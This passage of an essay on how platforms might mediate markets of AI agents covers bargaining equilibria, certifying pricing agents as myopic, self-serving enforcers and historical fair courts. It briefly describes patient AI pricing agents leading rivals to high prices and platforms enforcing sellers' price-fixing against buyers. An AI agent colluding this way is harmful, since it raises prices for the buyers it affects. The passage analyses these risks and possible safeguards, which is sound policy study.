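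In one of their examples, two parties choose agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a good, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a market-price tool that wins it a larger share. If the platform doesn't intervene, both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. Both would do better with good models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, they still choose cheap models, but the first party gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second party is slightly worse off.

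Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data on how 13 language models had bargained with each other. When they restricted both sides to Gemini models, the total payoff in equilibrium rose by about 11 per cent. They had to exclude one older Gemini model, because including it allowed a second equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. Vouchers that the platform would pay only if both sides used the models it recommended raised the total by about 30 per cent, at a cost of a tenth of the original total. The platform could design these schemes only because it already knew how every pair of models would perform, and a real platform would have to keep learning this as new models appeared.

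Mediation at this stage could matter a great deal to whether firms use short-horizon agents, because a firm may not want a myopic agent if its rival has a patient one. A patient seller can lead a myopic rival to a high price and profit from it. A platform could admit only pricing agents that an auditor had certified as myopic, if auditors could find a reliable test. The platform would also have to count the buyers' payoffs, or it would favour agents that collude. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that a mediator can harm outsiders and suggest including those outsiders in the model as players.

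### When the enforcer serves itself

A platform that restricts its users to one family of models may be trying to raise their welfare or to sell those models. In the simulated town, the organisation that ran the host used it to protect its own agents, and a real platform could do the same more discreetly.

An enforcer can also favour whoever pays it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. They cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A company that certified agents as myopic or honest would face the same temptation if the agents' developers were its customers. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work.

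One reply is that an enforcer's future income keeps it honest. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the threat that makes enforcers punish cheats will also stop them from robbing the people they protect, if everyone can see the robbery as easily as a failure to punish. Biased rulings are much harder to see, because a seller that loses a dispute can't easily tell whether the platform was biased or just disagreed with it.

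Limiting what the enforcer can do helps. In the ERC-8183 system, the evaluator can send the payment to the provider or back to the client, but can't take it. Appeals also help if they go to someone independent. Merchants could appeal against the wardens of the Champagne fairs, and in 1296 the city of Milan appealed to the Parlement de Paris against a ban. But the Parlement belonged to the same crown whose officials seized the Flemish merchants' goods a few months later.

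Competition between enforcers may be a better protection. Merchants at the fairs could often choose between the courts of the count, the town and the church, and Edwards and Ogilvie think this gave each court a reason to judge fairly. However, Milgrom and colleagues argue that reputation systems work best when they cover many traders. A ban from a small fair meant little because the trader could still go to Champagne. The largest platform can therefore deter cheats most effectively, but it is also the hardest to leave. If agents could take their records from one platform to another, smaller platforms would be more effective at deterring cheats.

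Madmon and Tennenholtz add that mediators should explain their rules and intervene only where they can show that the market is failing. They also suggest requiring that no participant ends up worse off, a condition the ban on the market-price tool would not meet.

The enforcer may still not protect outsiders. In the 60-buyer market, a platform that charges 1 per cent of sales earns 1.2 a round when the price is 2 and 2.4 when it is 4, so it does better by enforcing the sellers' price-fixing contract unless more than half of the buyers leave. Making the buyers more patient wouldn't change this if they have nowhere else to go. If a cheaper platform exists, even a myopic buying agent will switch to it, because it saves money today. But whoever builds that platform will need the patience to wait for a return.
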